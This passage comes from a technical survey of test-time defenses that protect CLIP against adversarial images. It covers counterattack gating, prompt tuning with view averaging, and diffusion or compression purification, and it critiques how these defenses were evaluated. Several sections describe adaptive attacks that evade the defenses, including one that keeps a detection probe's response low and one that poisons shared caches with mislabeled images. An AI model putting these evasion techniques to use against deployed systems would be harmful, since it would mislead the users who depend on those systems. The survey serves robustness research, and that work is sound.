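where m carries over part of the previous directions, a technique known as momentum. The best value of λ was 0.05, which tilts the direction by less than three degrees. Because the update uses only signs, the tilt matters only where the gradient is already close to zero. If the gradient's entries followed a normal distribution, it would flip about 1.6% of the signs in the first step. Even so, raising λ from 0 to 0.05 increased robust accuracy from 27.3% to 31.5%, which is a lot for such a small change. Momentum gave a similar gain.

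DOC also replaces TTC's hard threshold with a gradual one. It averages the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and those of several noisy copies, and subtracts the result from 1 to get a score c. The counterattack then gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(τ − c)))

and the random starting noise gets the rest. Here τ is a fixed threshold. With γ = 100 and τ = 0.17, a score of 0.15 gives the counterattack a weight of 0.88, and a score of 0.19 gives it 0.12.

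This formula is a better guide to implementing DOC than the paper's description of it. According to the text, a low score indicates a clean image, but the formula gives low scores the strongest counterattack, which is consistent with false stability. The threshold experiments also support the formula, since lowering τ improves clean accuracy and reduces robustness.

Starting from TTC, the new search alone raised robust accuracy from 21.4% to 31.8% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. The new gate alone raised clean accuracy from 55.7% to 58.2% and robust accuracy by 2 points.

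### Stronger noise as the signal: drift gating

Malik, Naseer and Khan accept that false stability exists but doubt that it makes a good signal. In *Beyond False Stability*, they gradually increased the noise and found that attacked images drift slightly less than clean ones under weak noise but much more under strong noise. They found the same reversal with Gaussian noise, and large changes of color or geometry also moved attacked images more than clean ones. They suggest that an attacked embedding sits in a small, fragile pocket, which it leaves only when the noise is strong.

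Their gate uses noise of up to 24/255 and a threshold of 0.85. An image that stays below the threshold goes to plain CLIP without the added noise. Replacing TTC's gate with this one raised clean accuracy by 11.5 points without meaningfully reducing robustness.

However, Malik, Naseer and Khan chose the threshold to maximize the average of clean and robust accuracy on the same eight datasets, under the same attack, which helped their results. Xing and colleagues set theirs using only clean images. The signal also largely disappears on adversarially fine-tuned encoders, so the gate doesn't work there.

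In the same study, adding random noise of up to 48/255 to every image, without using gradients, raised robust accuracy from almost zero to 60.5%, compared with about 70% for TTC. Against attacks computed on plain CLIP, much of the benefit of counterattacks seems to come from disturbing the image enough, and choosing the direction carefully adds a smaller amount. The earlier conclusion that random noise is useless holds only for weak noise.

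### Several views: MAC

MAC (Multi-view guided Adaptive Counterattack) works on two versions of each image, the original and a slightly altered copy. The copy always has a small random rotation, shift and change of scale, and may also have blur, noise or a change of color. MAC counterattacks both with four steps and a budget of 8/255, then averages their class scores.

MAC, the defense in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, in effect runs two independent counterattacks, although Kim and Um describe the counterattack as guided jointly by the views. Their objective is the combined distance over all views, and its square is a sum with one separate term per view, so one view's perturbation has no effect on the direction of another's.

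MAC's gate is the more important change. It alters each view once more at random and measures the relative movement d of the embedding. The counterattack on that view then gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − 0.7)/0.01))

w acts almost as a switch, rising from 0.27 at d = 0.69 to 0.73 at d = 0.71. MAC counterattacks the views that move a lot, which is the opposite of what TTC's gate does. On 20 datasets, average movement rose steadily with attack strength, whereas TTC's drift ratio rose on some and fell on others.

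Kim and Um's ablations suggest that the gate accounts for most of the improvement. Going from one view to two added nearly 5 points of robust accuracy, while replacing TTC's signal with theirs added 37.7. Removing the rotation, shift and scaling cut robust accuracy from 45.2% to 6.0%, probably because d then rarely reaches 0.7. The high threshold also explains why MAC does poorly against weak attacks, which move the embedding less and often fail to trigger the gate. Robust accuracy fell to 17.5% against an attack that Kim and Um designed with MAC's pipeline in mind.

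### Strength set for each image: ReACT-CLIP

TTC's number of steps is a guess about the attacker's budget. ReACT-CLIP, from Malik and colleagues, estimates the necessary correction from the image itself. It moves the embedding rather than computing a counterattack on the pixels, and it uses noisy copies of the image to find the direction.

The method first adds weak and then stronger Gaussian noise, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.05 on a color scale from 0 to 1. If the embedding moves by d_low and d_high, the relative increase is

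r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low

This combines false stability with its reversal. An attacked image tends to have a small d_low and a large d_high, so r is high, and it generally grows with the attacker's budget. ReACT-CLIP then sets the noise level for the correction to

σ = 0.03 + 0.042r

It averages the embeddings of ten copies with this much noise to get an anchor a, then replaces the original embedding f with f + 2(a − f), which is the same distance from the anchor but on the opposite side. If the two movements are 0.2 and 0.5, for example, r is 1.5 and σ is 0.093, or about 24 color levels.

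A separate test determines whether to correct an image. It measures how much the class probabilities change when the image is slightly altered, adds this to r, and applies the correction if the sum reaches 0.7. The added term helps with weak attacks, for which r alone is often ambiguous. It also raised the share of clean images left uncorrected from 74% to 95%.

Robust accuracy stayed between 58% and 61% at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. With a fixed noise level, it fell to 10.6% at the largest budget, so adjusting the strength works against these attacks. But Malik and colleagues fitted the formula for σ to PGD images computed on plain CLIP, using Caltech256, one of the 12 test datasets. They also attacked only the images that CLIP had classified correctly. The remaining third were tested unperturbed, and any that the defense corrected counted toward robust accuracy, which makes the figures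 higher than if every image had been attacked.

### Detection first: Backdoor as Probe

The method from Wang and colleagues looks for signs of an attack inside the encoder. They took 1,000 ImageNet images, attacked them with PGD at 1/255, and recorded how the attack changed the activations h in the sixth layer. From the average change they kept the part that lies in directions clean images hardly use. This gives a trigger direction t. They then chose an output direction y, derived from an arbitrary text such as "a white teapot", and edited one weight matrix W:

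W′ = W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖²

The edited layer adds y to its output whenever its input contains t, much as a backdoor makes a model respond to a hidden trigger. The defense measures the output along y and flags the image if the result is at least 1.93. Because t has length 5 and y has length 40, the edit adds 8 to this measurement for every unit of h along t. A quarter of a unit is therefore enough to flag an image whose response would otherwise be zero.

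Detection doesn't require the edit. The response is a linear function of h, so a defender could compute it outside the model without changing the weights.

Images that the probe flags get two steps of the push that TTC uses, then one step toward the activations typical of clean images. Without the push, robust accuracy fell from 52.3% to 22.3%. The defense adds no noise to images that the probe doesn't flag.

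Wang and colleagues also tried an attack that raises the edited model's classification loss while keeping the probe's response low. On ImageNet, it reduced robust accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%. But the attack's objective leaves out the three correction steps, so an attacker who included them might reduce accuracy further.

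## Tuning the prompt and averaging over views

A defender can average CLIP's predictions over many views of the image, or tune the text prompt to suit the image, instead of counterattacking. R-TPT (robust test-time prompt tuning), from Sheng and colleagues, does both, and several newer methods build on it. Most of its measured robustness comes from the averaging rather than the prompt tuning.

### Ordinary prompt tuning

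Shu and colleagues designed test-time prompt tuning (TPT) in 2022 to help CLIP with unusual images, not attacked ones. TPT tunes four prompt vectors, which start out as the embeddings of the words "a photo of a". For each incoming image, the procedure is:

1. Make 63 randomly altered copies, for example by cropping and mirroring, and add the original.
2. Classify all 64 views and keep only the most confident predictions, because a random crop may have missed the object.
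3. Average the predictions that remain.
4. Take one gradient step on the four vectors to make this average more confident.
5. Classify the original image with the new prompt.

Confidence here means low entropy. The entropy of a prediction p is H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) log p(k). It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.

Sheng and colleagues tested TPT on eight datasets with the ResNet50 version of CLIP. TPT raised average clean accuracy from 53.2% to 55.2%. Robust accuracy at 1/255 rose only from 2.4% to 3.6%, even though the attack targeted CLIP before any tuning.

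TPT fails for two reasons. First, a successful attack makes CLIP very confident in the wrong class, so the attacked original easily passes the filter in step 2 and pulls the average toward that class. Second, the tuning changes only the text embeddings. The image embedding stays where the attack put it, often far past the class boundary, and one small step on the prompt rarely moves the boundary that far.

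### Splitting the entropy

R-TPT changes the objective in step 4. Let pᵢ be the prediction for view i, B the number of views kept, and p̄ their average. Since p̄(k) is the mean of the pᵢ(k),

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄(k) log p̄(k) = −(1/B) Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢ(k) log p̄(k)

Replacing log p̄(k) with log pᵢ(k) − log( pᵢ(k) / p̄(k) ) splits this into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/B) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + (1/B) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

The first part is the average entropy of the views' predictions. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) = Σₖ pᵢ(k) log( pᵢ(k) / p̄(k) ), which measures how far a view's prediction is from the average. TPT therefore makes the predictions more confident and more similar across views.

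Suppose there are two classes, the wrong one first, and two views. The attacked original gives (0.99, 0.01), and a crop that has broken up the perturbation gives (0.20, 0.80). Their average is (0.595, 0.405). Using natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat:

| | Entropy | Divergence from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked original | 0.056 | 0.467 |
| Crop | 0.500 | 0.327 |
| Mean | 0.278 | 0.397 |

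The two means sum to 0.675, the entropy of the average prediction. TPT minimizes this entropy, and more than half of it is disagreement between a wrong view and a right one. The average favors the wrong class, so the easiest way to reduce its entropy is to move the crop's prediction toward the wrong class too.

R-TPT drops the divergence term and minimizes only the average entropy of the views, which reverses the direction of the update in this example. Suppose a small change to the prompt shifts both views' log-odds toward the wrong class by the same amount. The entropy of the average then falls at a rate of 0.033 per unit of shift, so TPT makes the change. The average of the two entropies rises at a rate of 0.088, so R-TPT moves the prompt the other way. The attacked view has little influence on R-TPT's update because its probabilities are close to 0 and 1 and barely respond to a small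 shift.

On a clean image, CLIP's predictions for the confident views mostly agree, so the divergence is small and the two objectives are nearly the same. Dropping the divergence term helps under attack only if CLIP's predictions for the crops already lean toward the correct class. If CLIP favors the wrong class for a crop, R-TPT increases its confidence in that class.

### Weighting views by their neighbors

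R-TPT doesn't rely on the original image for its final answer. It averages the predictions of all the views, giving more weight to those whose embeddings have close neighbors. The score of view i is its average cosine similarity to the K views most similar to it:

rᵢ = (1/K) Σⱼ cos(fᵢ, fⱼ), for the K nearest neighbors j

A softmax turns the scores into weights. The idea is that crops of an attacked image still resemble one another more than they resemble the attacked original. Sheng and colleagues found that the original gets a high weight when clean and a weight near zero when attacked. Results changed little when K varied from 10 to 30.

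Anyone reimplementing this should check how the code scales the scores. If the attacked original scores 0.80 and a crop scores 0.85, a plain softmax gives the crop only 5% more weight than the original. Dividing the scores by 0.01 first, as CLIP does with its similarities, gives the crop about 148 times the original's weight. The paper describes a plain softmax, but weights near zero would require similar scaling.

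### How much averaging contributes

Sheng and colleagues also tested the parts of R-TPT separately. The table shows average accuracy in percent with ResNet50 at 1/255, on the eight fine-grained datasets and on ImageNet with four of its variants.

| Method | Fine-grained: clean | Fine-grained: robust | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 53.2 | 2.4 | 44.2 | 0.3 |
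| Entropy tuning only | 55.2 | 3.6 | 47.2 | 0.7 |
| Plain averaging | 50.6 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 29.5 |
| Plain averaging and tuning | 53.3 | 44.3 | 46.7 | 34.2 |
| Weighted averaging | 51.6 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 33.4 |
| Full R-TPT | 53.7 | 45.8 | 47.1 | 35.4 |

Plain averaging accounts for 90% of R-TPT's gain in robustness on the fine-grained datasets and 83% on ImageNet and its variants. Tuning helps clean accuracy more than robustness, and makes up for the clean accuracy that averaging loses. Someone who needs a simple defense could skip tuning, which would eliminate all gradient computation and lower robust accuracy by only 1.5 to 2 points.

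The table doesn't show whether dropping the divergence term helps. The row for entropy tuning alone is identical to the paper's results for ordinary TPT, and no row combines averaging with TPT's original objective.

Averaging also accounted for most of the gain in robust accuracy on a TeCoA encoder, which Sheng and colleagues attacked at 4/255. Plain averaging raised robust accuracy from 13.1% to 19.8%, and the full method, R-TPT, raised it to 21.7%. R-TPT lowered clean accuracy from 33.4% to 30.9%.

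TTE only averages over views. Xing and colleagues tested a version with nine views: the uncropped mirror image, four crops, and the mirror images of those crops. Over 16 datasets, its robust accuracy was 33.3% at 1/255 and 7.8% at 4/255. Its clean accuracy was 61.8%, slightly above plain CLIP's. At 1/255, TTE did better than Xing and colleagues' own counterattack on CIFAR10, CIFAR100, STL10 and Caltech101.

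TTE's results varied a great deal between runs, however. Over three runs, the standard deviation was 4.0 points at 1/255 and 3.2 points at 4/255, while TTC's at 1/255 was 0.02. If every image had its own random crops, their effects would mostly average out over thousands of images. On OxfordPets, which has 3,669 test images, independent crops would produce a standard deviation of less than one point, but the measured value was 7.3. The average over all 16 datasets also varied about as much as a typical single dataset, so results on the datasets must have risen and fallen together. Each run probably drew its crop positions once and used them for every image. Anyone who deploys TTE this way should test several sets of positions. The crops would also no longer be random to an attacker who learned the positions.

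MTA, which Zanella and Ben Ayed proposed in 2024, looks for the densest region among the view embeddings instead of averaging the predictions. It uses mean shift, a procedure that repeatedly moves a point to the weighted average of the embeddings near it until the point stops moving. MTA wasn't designed for attacked images, and in tests by Sheng and colleagues it had better clean accuracy than plain averaging but lower robust accuracy (30.6% against 41.3% on ResNet50 at 1/255).

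### Choosing better views

If averaging matters most, the obvious way to improve R-TPT is to choose or weight the views better. *SS-TPT* (Kim and Um, June 2026) scores each view on stability and suitability. Stability measures how little the prediction changes when the view is slightly altered again, such as by a rotation of up to five degrees. Suitability is the inverse of the view's average squared distance from the other views. For embeddings of length 1, suitability ranks views exactly as R-TPT's score would if every other view counted as a neighbor, so stability is the new part.

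SS-TPT rescales its suitability and stability scores to run from 0 to 1, combines them into Z = 0.4 · suitability + 0.6 · stability, and weights each view in proportion to exp(Z/0.25). The best view therefore gets at most e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of the worst. If the original attacked image has Z = 0 and 15 other views each have Z = 0.6, the original gets about 0.6% of the total weight.

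The method also brings back the divergence term that R-TPT dropped, but compares each view with the weighted average of the others instead of the plain average of all views. Views with low scores therefore have little influence on the average that other views are compared with. In Kim and Um's ablation, using the new weights only in the final prediction raised robust accuracy from 40.8% to 45.5%. Adding the modified divergence term raised it to 46.8%.

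With ResNet50 at 1/255 and 15 altered copies per image, SS-TPT reaches 46.8% across ten datasets, against 40.4% for R-TPT and 34.2% for plain averaging. Its advantage is larger with only one altered copy, where it reaches 25.8%, against 10.1% and 3.2%. Each view then has only the other as a neighbor, so neither R-TPT's score nor suitability can distinguish them. Stability can distinguish them, so this result is the clearest evidence that stability is useful.

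SS-TPT's advantage over R-TPT almost disappears with many views. Kim and Um also ran SS-TPT with 63 altered copies on the eight datasets Sheng and colleagues used. Excluding Aircraft, where R-TPT's published robust accuracy repeats the clean figure, SS-TPT averages 50.4% and R-TPT 49.9%. With 15 copies on the same seven datasets, SS-TPT averages 49.6%, but R-TPT drops to 42.8% in Kim and Um's run. SS-TPT's main benefit is therefore that it needs fewer views. That benefit may depend on how R-TPT is set up, since R-TPT lost only one point on UCF101 when Sheng and colleagues cut the views from 64 to 16.

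*Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (Hai, Wang and Wei, 2026), which appeared a month before SS-TPT, introduces A-TPT, a method that changes how the views are made. Random alterations can destroy the small details that distinguish, say, two breeds of dog. A-TPT first computes an attention map, which estimates how much each patch of the image contributes to CLIP's decision. The usual method multiplies attention values by their gradients, but attacks make the resulting map patchy. A-TPT instead uses gradients with respect to the patches' internal representations and combines only the last two layers.

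They then blend a mildly altered view b, made by flipping and center-cropping, with a heavily altered one x̃:

x = (1 − λ) · b + λ · x̃

The mixing strength λ is lower where attention is high, so the important regions stay mostly intact. The final average gives less weight to views with scattered attention. Each view's weight is proportional to exp(−TV), where TV is the total variation of its attention map, or the sum of the absolute differences between neighboring patches. For example, a strip of four patches with attention 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 has a total variation of 0.5. Rearranging the values as 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0 raises the total variation to 1.5 and makes the weight 2.7 times smaller.

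On eight datasets, with the ViT-B/16 encoder and a 100-step attack at 4/255, A-TPT reached 45.7% robust accuracy, compared with 39.9% for R-TPT and 31.9% for plain averaging. Its clean accuracy was 63.0%, above plain CLIP's 61.4%. The new views and the new weights help only when used with the corrected attention map. Without it, together they reached 32.3% robust accuracy.

The gain may not extend beyond fine-grained tasks. On ImageNet and its variants with ResNet50, A-TPT averaged 35.8% and R-TPT 35.4%. Hai and colleagues describe their ResNet50 attack as a single step, but their R-TPT figures match those Sheng and colleagues obtained with seven steps. If both descriptions are right, the comparison favors A-TPT because it faced fewer attack steps. Protecting the important regions also protects whatever the attacker has put there, which could be a serious weakness against someone who knows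 the defense.

### Using data from outside the image

R-TPT, SS-TPT and A-TPT use only CLIP, the class names and the image. TAPT and RITA use more, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of the other three.

TAPT is the oldest of these R-TPT-style defenses. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TAPT*, tune vectors on the image side as well as the text side. The image-side vectors go into the image encoder together with the patches, so the tuning can move the image embedding itself, which no change to the text prompt can do. TAPT keeps the most confident 10% of 64 views and takes one step to minimize

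H(p̄) + α · D_adv + (1 − α) · D_clean, with α = 0.5

D_adv and D_clean compare the mean and variance of the views' embeddings, layer by layer, with two sets of values stored in advance from ImageNet, one from prompts trained to resist attacks and the other from ordinary prompts. TAPT keeps the full entropy of the average, including the divergence term that R-TPT drops, so it relies on the stored statistics to counteract a misleading view.

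The starting vectors also come from outside the image, because Wang and colleagues trained them on attacked, labeled ImageNet images, a method called adversarial prompt tuning. With ViT-B/16 and separate text and image vectors, these starting prompts averaged 17.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 over 11 datasets, and tuning them for each image added 36.6 points. Tuning can therefore contribute much more when it reaches the image encoder, although the paper doesn't compare TAPT with plain averaging. Kim and Um switched off the ImageNet-trained starting point when they used TAPT as a baseline, so their version is a weaker defense than the original.

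TAPT resets its vectors after every image. Wang and colleagues tried resetting them less often, so that later images could benefit from earlier ones. With a reset every 32 images, robust accuracy rose from 49.9% to 51.6% on ImageNet but fell from 47.9% to 44.5% on average over ten other datasets. Without any resets, it fell to 0.5% on ImageNet and 3.8% on the others. They recommend resetting after every image, partly because an attacker could otherwise submit images that corrupt the prompt for later users.

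RITA, which appeared in July 2026, carries information from one image to the next. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*, use a language model to write descriptions of each class and represent the class by several text embeddings instead of one. They compare the set of views with the set of texts by optimal transport, which matches the two sets so that the total distance between paired items is as small as possible.

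Suppose there are two views and two texts for a class, and the distance between a view and a text is 1 minus their cosine similarity. View 1 is 0.70 from text A and 0.74 from text B, while view 2 is 0.80 from A and 0.72 from B. Matching view 1 to A and view 2 to B gives an average distance of 0.71, compared with 0.77 for the other pairing. RITA also includes a term that spreads the matches out a little, and it chooses the class with the smallest distance.

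RITA's use of optimal transport resembles plain averaging in that every view must have equal weight in the match, so it can't ignore the attacked original. If each class had only one text, there would be only one possible matching, and the optimal transport distance would be 1 minus the average similarity over all views. The benefit over plain averaging must therefore come from having several texts per class.

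RITA also saves the embeddings of confident views in a cache, sorted by predicted class, and compares later images with them. This cache conflicts with the paper's statement that RITA handles each test image independently. An attacker could also fill it with mislabeled examples by submitting images whose views are confidently misclassified. The same risk led Wang and colleagues to reset their prompts.

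The table compares the three methods from 2026 with R-TPT and plain averaging. Figures are average robust accuracy in percent under PGD on plain CLIP.

| New method | Encoder | Steps, budget | Plain averaging | R-TPT | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-TPT | ViT-B/16 | 100, 4/255 | 31.9 | 39.9 | 45.7 |
| SS-TPT | ResNet50 | 7, 1/255 | 34.2 | 40.4 | 46.8 |
| RITA | ViT-B/16 | 7, 1/255 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 52.7 |

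In the RITA study, plain averaging beats R-TPT and comes within 1.1 points of the new method. The averaging baseline probably used the generated class descriptions too, since its clean accuracy on textures is 50.9%, compared with the 43.2% Sheng and colleagues got with the same encoder. If so, better descriptions help about as much as the more complicated techniques. Zhu and colleagues also changed the number of views or turned off the descriptions for some datasets, which makes the 1.1-point lead even less convincing.

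RITA's reported gain in clean accuracy also needs correcting. The paper lists an average of 53.2% for plain CLIP on ViT-B/16, but its figures for every dataset match the ResNet50 results of Sheng and colleagues. Their ViT-B/16 average was 61.4%, so RITA's 62.0% is an improvement of 0.6 points rather than the 8.8 points implied by the paper's baseline.

### Perturbations that survive cropping

If averaging over views works because it disrupts how closely the perturbation fits the original image, then a less closely fitted perturbation should do more damage against this defense, even if it is worse at fooling plain CLIP.

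Several results support this. The DI attack randomly resizes and pads the image while it computes the perturbation. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, plain CLIP kept 4.9% accuracy under DI and 1.8% under ordinary PGD. The defenses, however, did worse under DI than under PGD. Accuracy fell from 51.6% to 45.7% with plain averaging, from 50.5% to 44.2% with R-TPT, and from 52.7% to 46.2% with RITA. Sheng and colleagues found a similar reversal on a dataset of flowers. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label, left plain CLIP with 0.4% accuracy and R-TPT with 54.7%. FGSM, which takes a single large step, left plain CLIP with 4.8% and R-TPT with 49.2%.

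Longer attacks may make R-TPT look better. On ViT-B/16 at 4/255, Hai and colleagues report 39.9% accuracy for R-TPT under a 100-step attack, while Zhu and colleagues measured 33.1% under a seven-step one. The studies may differ in other ways, but the gap is another reason not to treat a 100-step attack on plain CLIP as a hard test.

None of these attacks uses the defense itself. Kim and Um built one that does, computing gradients through the whole SS-TPT pipeline, approximating the steps that have no usable gradient, and averaging over ten random draws per step. Robust accuracy fell from 81.0% to 69.3% on Caltech101 and from 34.6% to 22.1% on DTD, a dataset of textures. These results are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, because the attack takes only seven steps and ten draws may not average out the randomness of 15 altered copies.

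The same attack is less informative about the other defenses in that comparison. TTC's accuracy on Caltech101 was 47.4% under ordinary PGD but 54.5% under this attack, and DOC's rose from 46.7% to 57.9%. An attack designed for TTC should reduce its accuracy at least as much as ordinary PGD does. Kim and Um define the attack's loss on SS-TPT's prediction, so they probably made the images against SS-TPT and then tested the other methods on them.

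Zhu and colleagues also report an adaptive attack, which they describe as augmentation-aware. RITA kept 53.4% under it, more than the 52.7% it kept under ordinary PGD. The adaptive attack therefore missed perturbations that ordinary PGD had found, so the 53.4% is weak evidence of how robust RITA is.

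## Cleaning the image or its embedding before classification

Purification uses a model of what normal images or embeddings look like to move an input toward them before classifying it. Counterattacks and view averaging instead disturb an attacked image so that the perturbation stops working. Most purifiers were developed for conventional image classifiers, and their results may not carry over to CLIP. Of the recent methods in this section, MANI-Pure and CLIPure were tested with CLIP, while TARO and compression-based purification were tested only with conventional classifiers.

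### Adding noise, then removing it

A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such a model into a defense called DiffPure. It mixes the attacked image xₐ with Gaussian noise n:

xₜ = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · n

A smaller α means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The defender doesn't need to train on attacked images or retrain the classifier.

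The noise is much stronger than the attack. *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) runs 100 of 1,000 noising steps, which gives an α of about 0.90. If color values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion models, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 41 color levels, while an attack at 8/255 changes each value by at most 8 levels.

Nie and colleagues prove that noisy attacked images and noisy clean images become statistically more alike as the noise increases. They also bound the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x, with high probability:

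‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C√(e^(2γ) − 1) + C′γ

Here δ is the attacker's perturbation, C and C′ are constants, and γ grows with the amount of noise. Too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much destroys the object in the picture, so Nie and colleagues conclude that an intermediate amount works best.

The theorems don't guarantee that such a setting works well. The bound is lowest with no noise, when it equals the size of the perturbation, so it describes only the downside of purification. Adding noise to attacked and clean images can also make them more alike without making them very similar. Suppose an attack changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels. After the image is mixed with noise, the perturbation has a length of about 420 levels, while the noise in the perturbation's direction has a standard deviation of 41. The noise is much larger than the perturbation at any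 single pixel, but the pattern as a whole still stands out by ten standard deviations. Whether it disappears depends on the denoiser, a neural network that the attacker can also target.

Kang, Song and Li (2023) found in *DiffAttack* experiments that clean accuracy fell as they added more noise, while robust accuracy was highest with a moderate amount. Robust accuracy was lower with less noise because the attack's gradients were easier to compute, and with more noise because the classifier got too many images wrong even without an attack.

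### How better attacks lowered the figures

DiffPure removes noise in dozens of steps, and computing a gradient through all of them normally means keeping every step in memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this by solving a second equation that reconstructs the gradient. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later work found this figure too high.

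Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, examined these tests and recommended a stricter procedure, under which DiffPure's robust accuracy was only about 51%. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, lowered the figure to 45.8% with an attack that used many steps, many random draws and the full gradient, which they obtained by recomputing the purifier's intermediate steps instead of storing them. When they removed the noise with a different method, DDIM, robust accuracy was about 41% whether the purifier took 100 steps or one, so the extra steps added little protection.

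Lee and Kim proposed an improved purifier, but according to *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), they tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure and didn't design one for it. In a small test, Räber and colleagues reduced its accuracy to around 20% at 8/255.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes an attacker who knows the purifier's random draws. It concludes that the remaining robustness of diffusion-based purifiers depends on randomness to evade the attack, and that they do little to remove the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also found that purifiers rarely restore the clean image and mostly smooth the perturbation or redirect its effect.

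Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) proved in *DiffBreak* that gradient attacks on the whole system mainly steer the diffusion model, not the classifier, so the purifier itself produces adversarial images. They attributed the high robustness figures reported earlier to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purified each attacked image only once. Diffusion purification collapsed when the attacker could resubmit the same image.

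Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) made the same criticism of single-try tests in *DiffHammer*. They also found that averaging gradients over all random draws, the standard way to handle randomness, can work poorly when different draws require different perturbations. Their attack therefore focuses on the draws that are easiest to exploit.

### Optimizing the image: TARO

DiffPure generates a new image from a noisy version of the old one. Other purifiers keep the image and adjust its pixels in small steps, using the diffusion model only to decide where to move them. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, do this with two noise levels at once:

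1. Add a little noise to the current image and denoise it. The result, u_fine, keeps the details but may also keep part of the attack.
2. Add more noise to another copy and denoise that. The result, u_coarse, contains less of the attack but also less detail.
3. Compute the target u_coarse + γ(u_fine − u_coarse).
4. Move the image toward the target, then repeat with fresh noise.

Values of γ above 1 exaggerate whatever the coarse version lost. For example, if a color value is 130 in the fine version and 120 in the coarse one, γ = 1.5 gives a target of 135.

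Wesego and Rooshenas tested TARO with WideResNets, a family of conventional classifiers, not CLIP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, TARO-2, the version with two noise levels, had 88.3% accuracy under PGD with gradients averaged over 20 random draws. The second noise level seems to contribute little to this accuracy. At γ = 1, where the coarse version cancels out of the target, robust accuracy was still 85.9%, compared with 87.0% at γ = 1.5 in the same experiment. The 87.0% figure varied by 1.8 points between runs.

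That PGD attack used a one-step approximation of the gradient through the purifier. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack with gradients through every optimization step, TARO-2 dropped to 71.1%. An older optimizing purifier, Score-Opt-O, reached 74.2%. With only 128 images, TARO-2's figure has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the two methods may be equally good. But the 17-point drop is too large to be chance, which suggests that the approximate gradient made TARO-2 look better than it is.

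Another result suggests that the PGD attack at 8/255 may have missed many perturbations that would have fooled TARO-2. Wesego and Rooshenas also used attacks that limit the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each value. The other purifiers with results for both kinds of attack scored higher under the length limit, but TARO-2 fell from 88.3% to 69.2%. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the fine and coarse versions raised the 69.2% to 89.0%, but Wesego and Rooshenas didn't include TARO-2 with this penalty in the full AutoAttack test.

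A variant called TARO-2-AA did much better in that test, with 87.5%. It uses a second model, trained on adversarial perturbations, to check whether the difference between the attacked and purified images looks like an attack. Wesego and Rooshenas took this model from their earlier method AAOpt, which reached 85.5% without TARO's two noise levels. Most of the robustness under the strictest attack therefore seems to come from the trained model. This makes the defense depend on the attacks in its training data, which purification was supposed to avoid.

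Wesego and Rooshenas also ran the low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak*, which makes smooth changes over large areas of the image and limits them by how similar the image looks to the original, not by how much each color value changes. The attack reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%, while TARO-2-AA kept 90.1% over three trials of 64 images. TARO-2-AA's accuracy was lower under ordinary PGD, at 86.9%, so the low-frequency attack was not the hardest one for it. The comparison leaves out plain TARO-2. Attacking the trained perturbation model directly would be a better test.

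### Compressing the image

Lossy compression discards fine detail, which might include an adversarial perturbation. Räber and colleagues compressed and decompressed ImageNet images before passing them to a ResNet50 or a ViT-B/16. Neither model was CLIP, although one of CLIP's image encoders uses the ViT-B/16 architecture.

Räber and colleagues were interested in realism, meaning how closely decompressed images resemble natural ones. When a realistic compression model discards the exact texture of a tree's leaves, it fills in plausible leaves rather than leaving a blur. They argue that this keeps the image within the range the classifier was trained on and obscures what is left of the attack.

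The compression model, CRDR, has an adjustable level of realism. The table shows ResNet50's accuracy in percent on 5,000 images under a PGD attack at 4/255, with gradients computed through the compression.

| Realism | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 46.1 | 16.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| High | 62.0 | 36.1 | 20.8 | 19.2 |

Realism helps, and better clean accuracy explains only some of the advantage. After 400 attack steps, the high-realism version keeps 31% of its clean accuracy, while the low-realism version keeps 17%. Even so, the 400-step attack reduced the robustness measured with ten steps by almost half. Räber and colleagues use ten-step attacks to compare CRDR with DiffPure (38.7%) and Lee and Kim's purifier (42.2%), so longer attacks might lower all three figures in the same way.

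Hyperprior, another compression model, kept 78.9% accuracy after 400 steps of a gradient attack, close to its clean accuracy of 79.2%. Replacing its gradients with random numbers gave nearly the same result, so the real gradients had not helped the attack. Räber and colleagues then trained a small network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradients instead, which reduced accuracy to 1.0%.

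Compression may also combine poorly with adversarial training. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 classifiers that were already robust, and accuracy fell every time. The same could happen with a fine-tuned CLIP encoder, so the combination needs testing before use.

### Diffusion purification with CLIP: MANI-Pure

Huang and colleagues observed that perturbations are concentrated in an image's high frequencies, which carry fine detail such as edges and grain. Low frequencies carry the broad shapes. DiffPure adds equally strong noise at all frequencies, so it damages shapes that the attack has barely changed.

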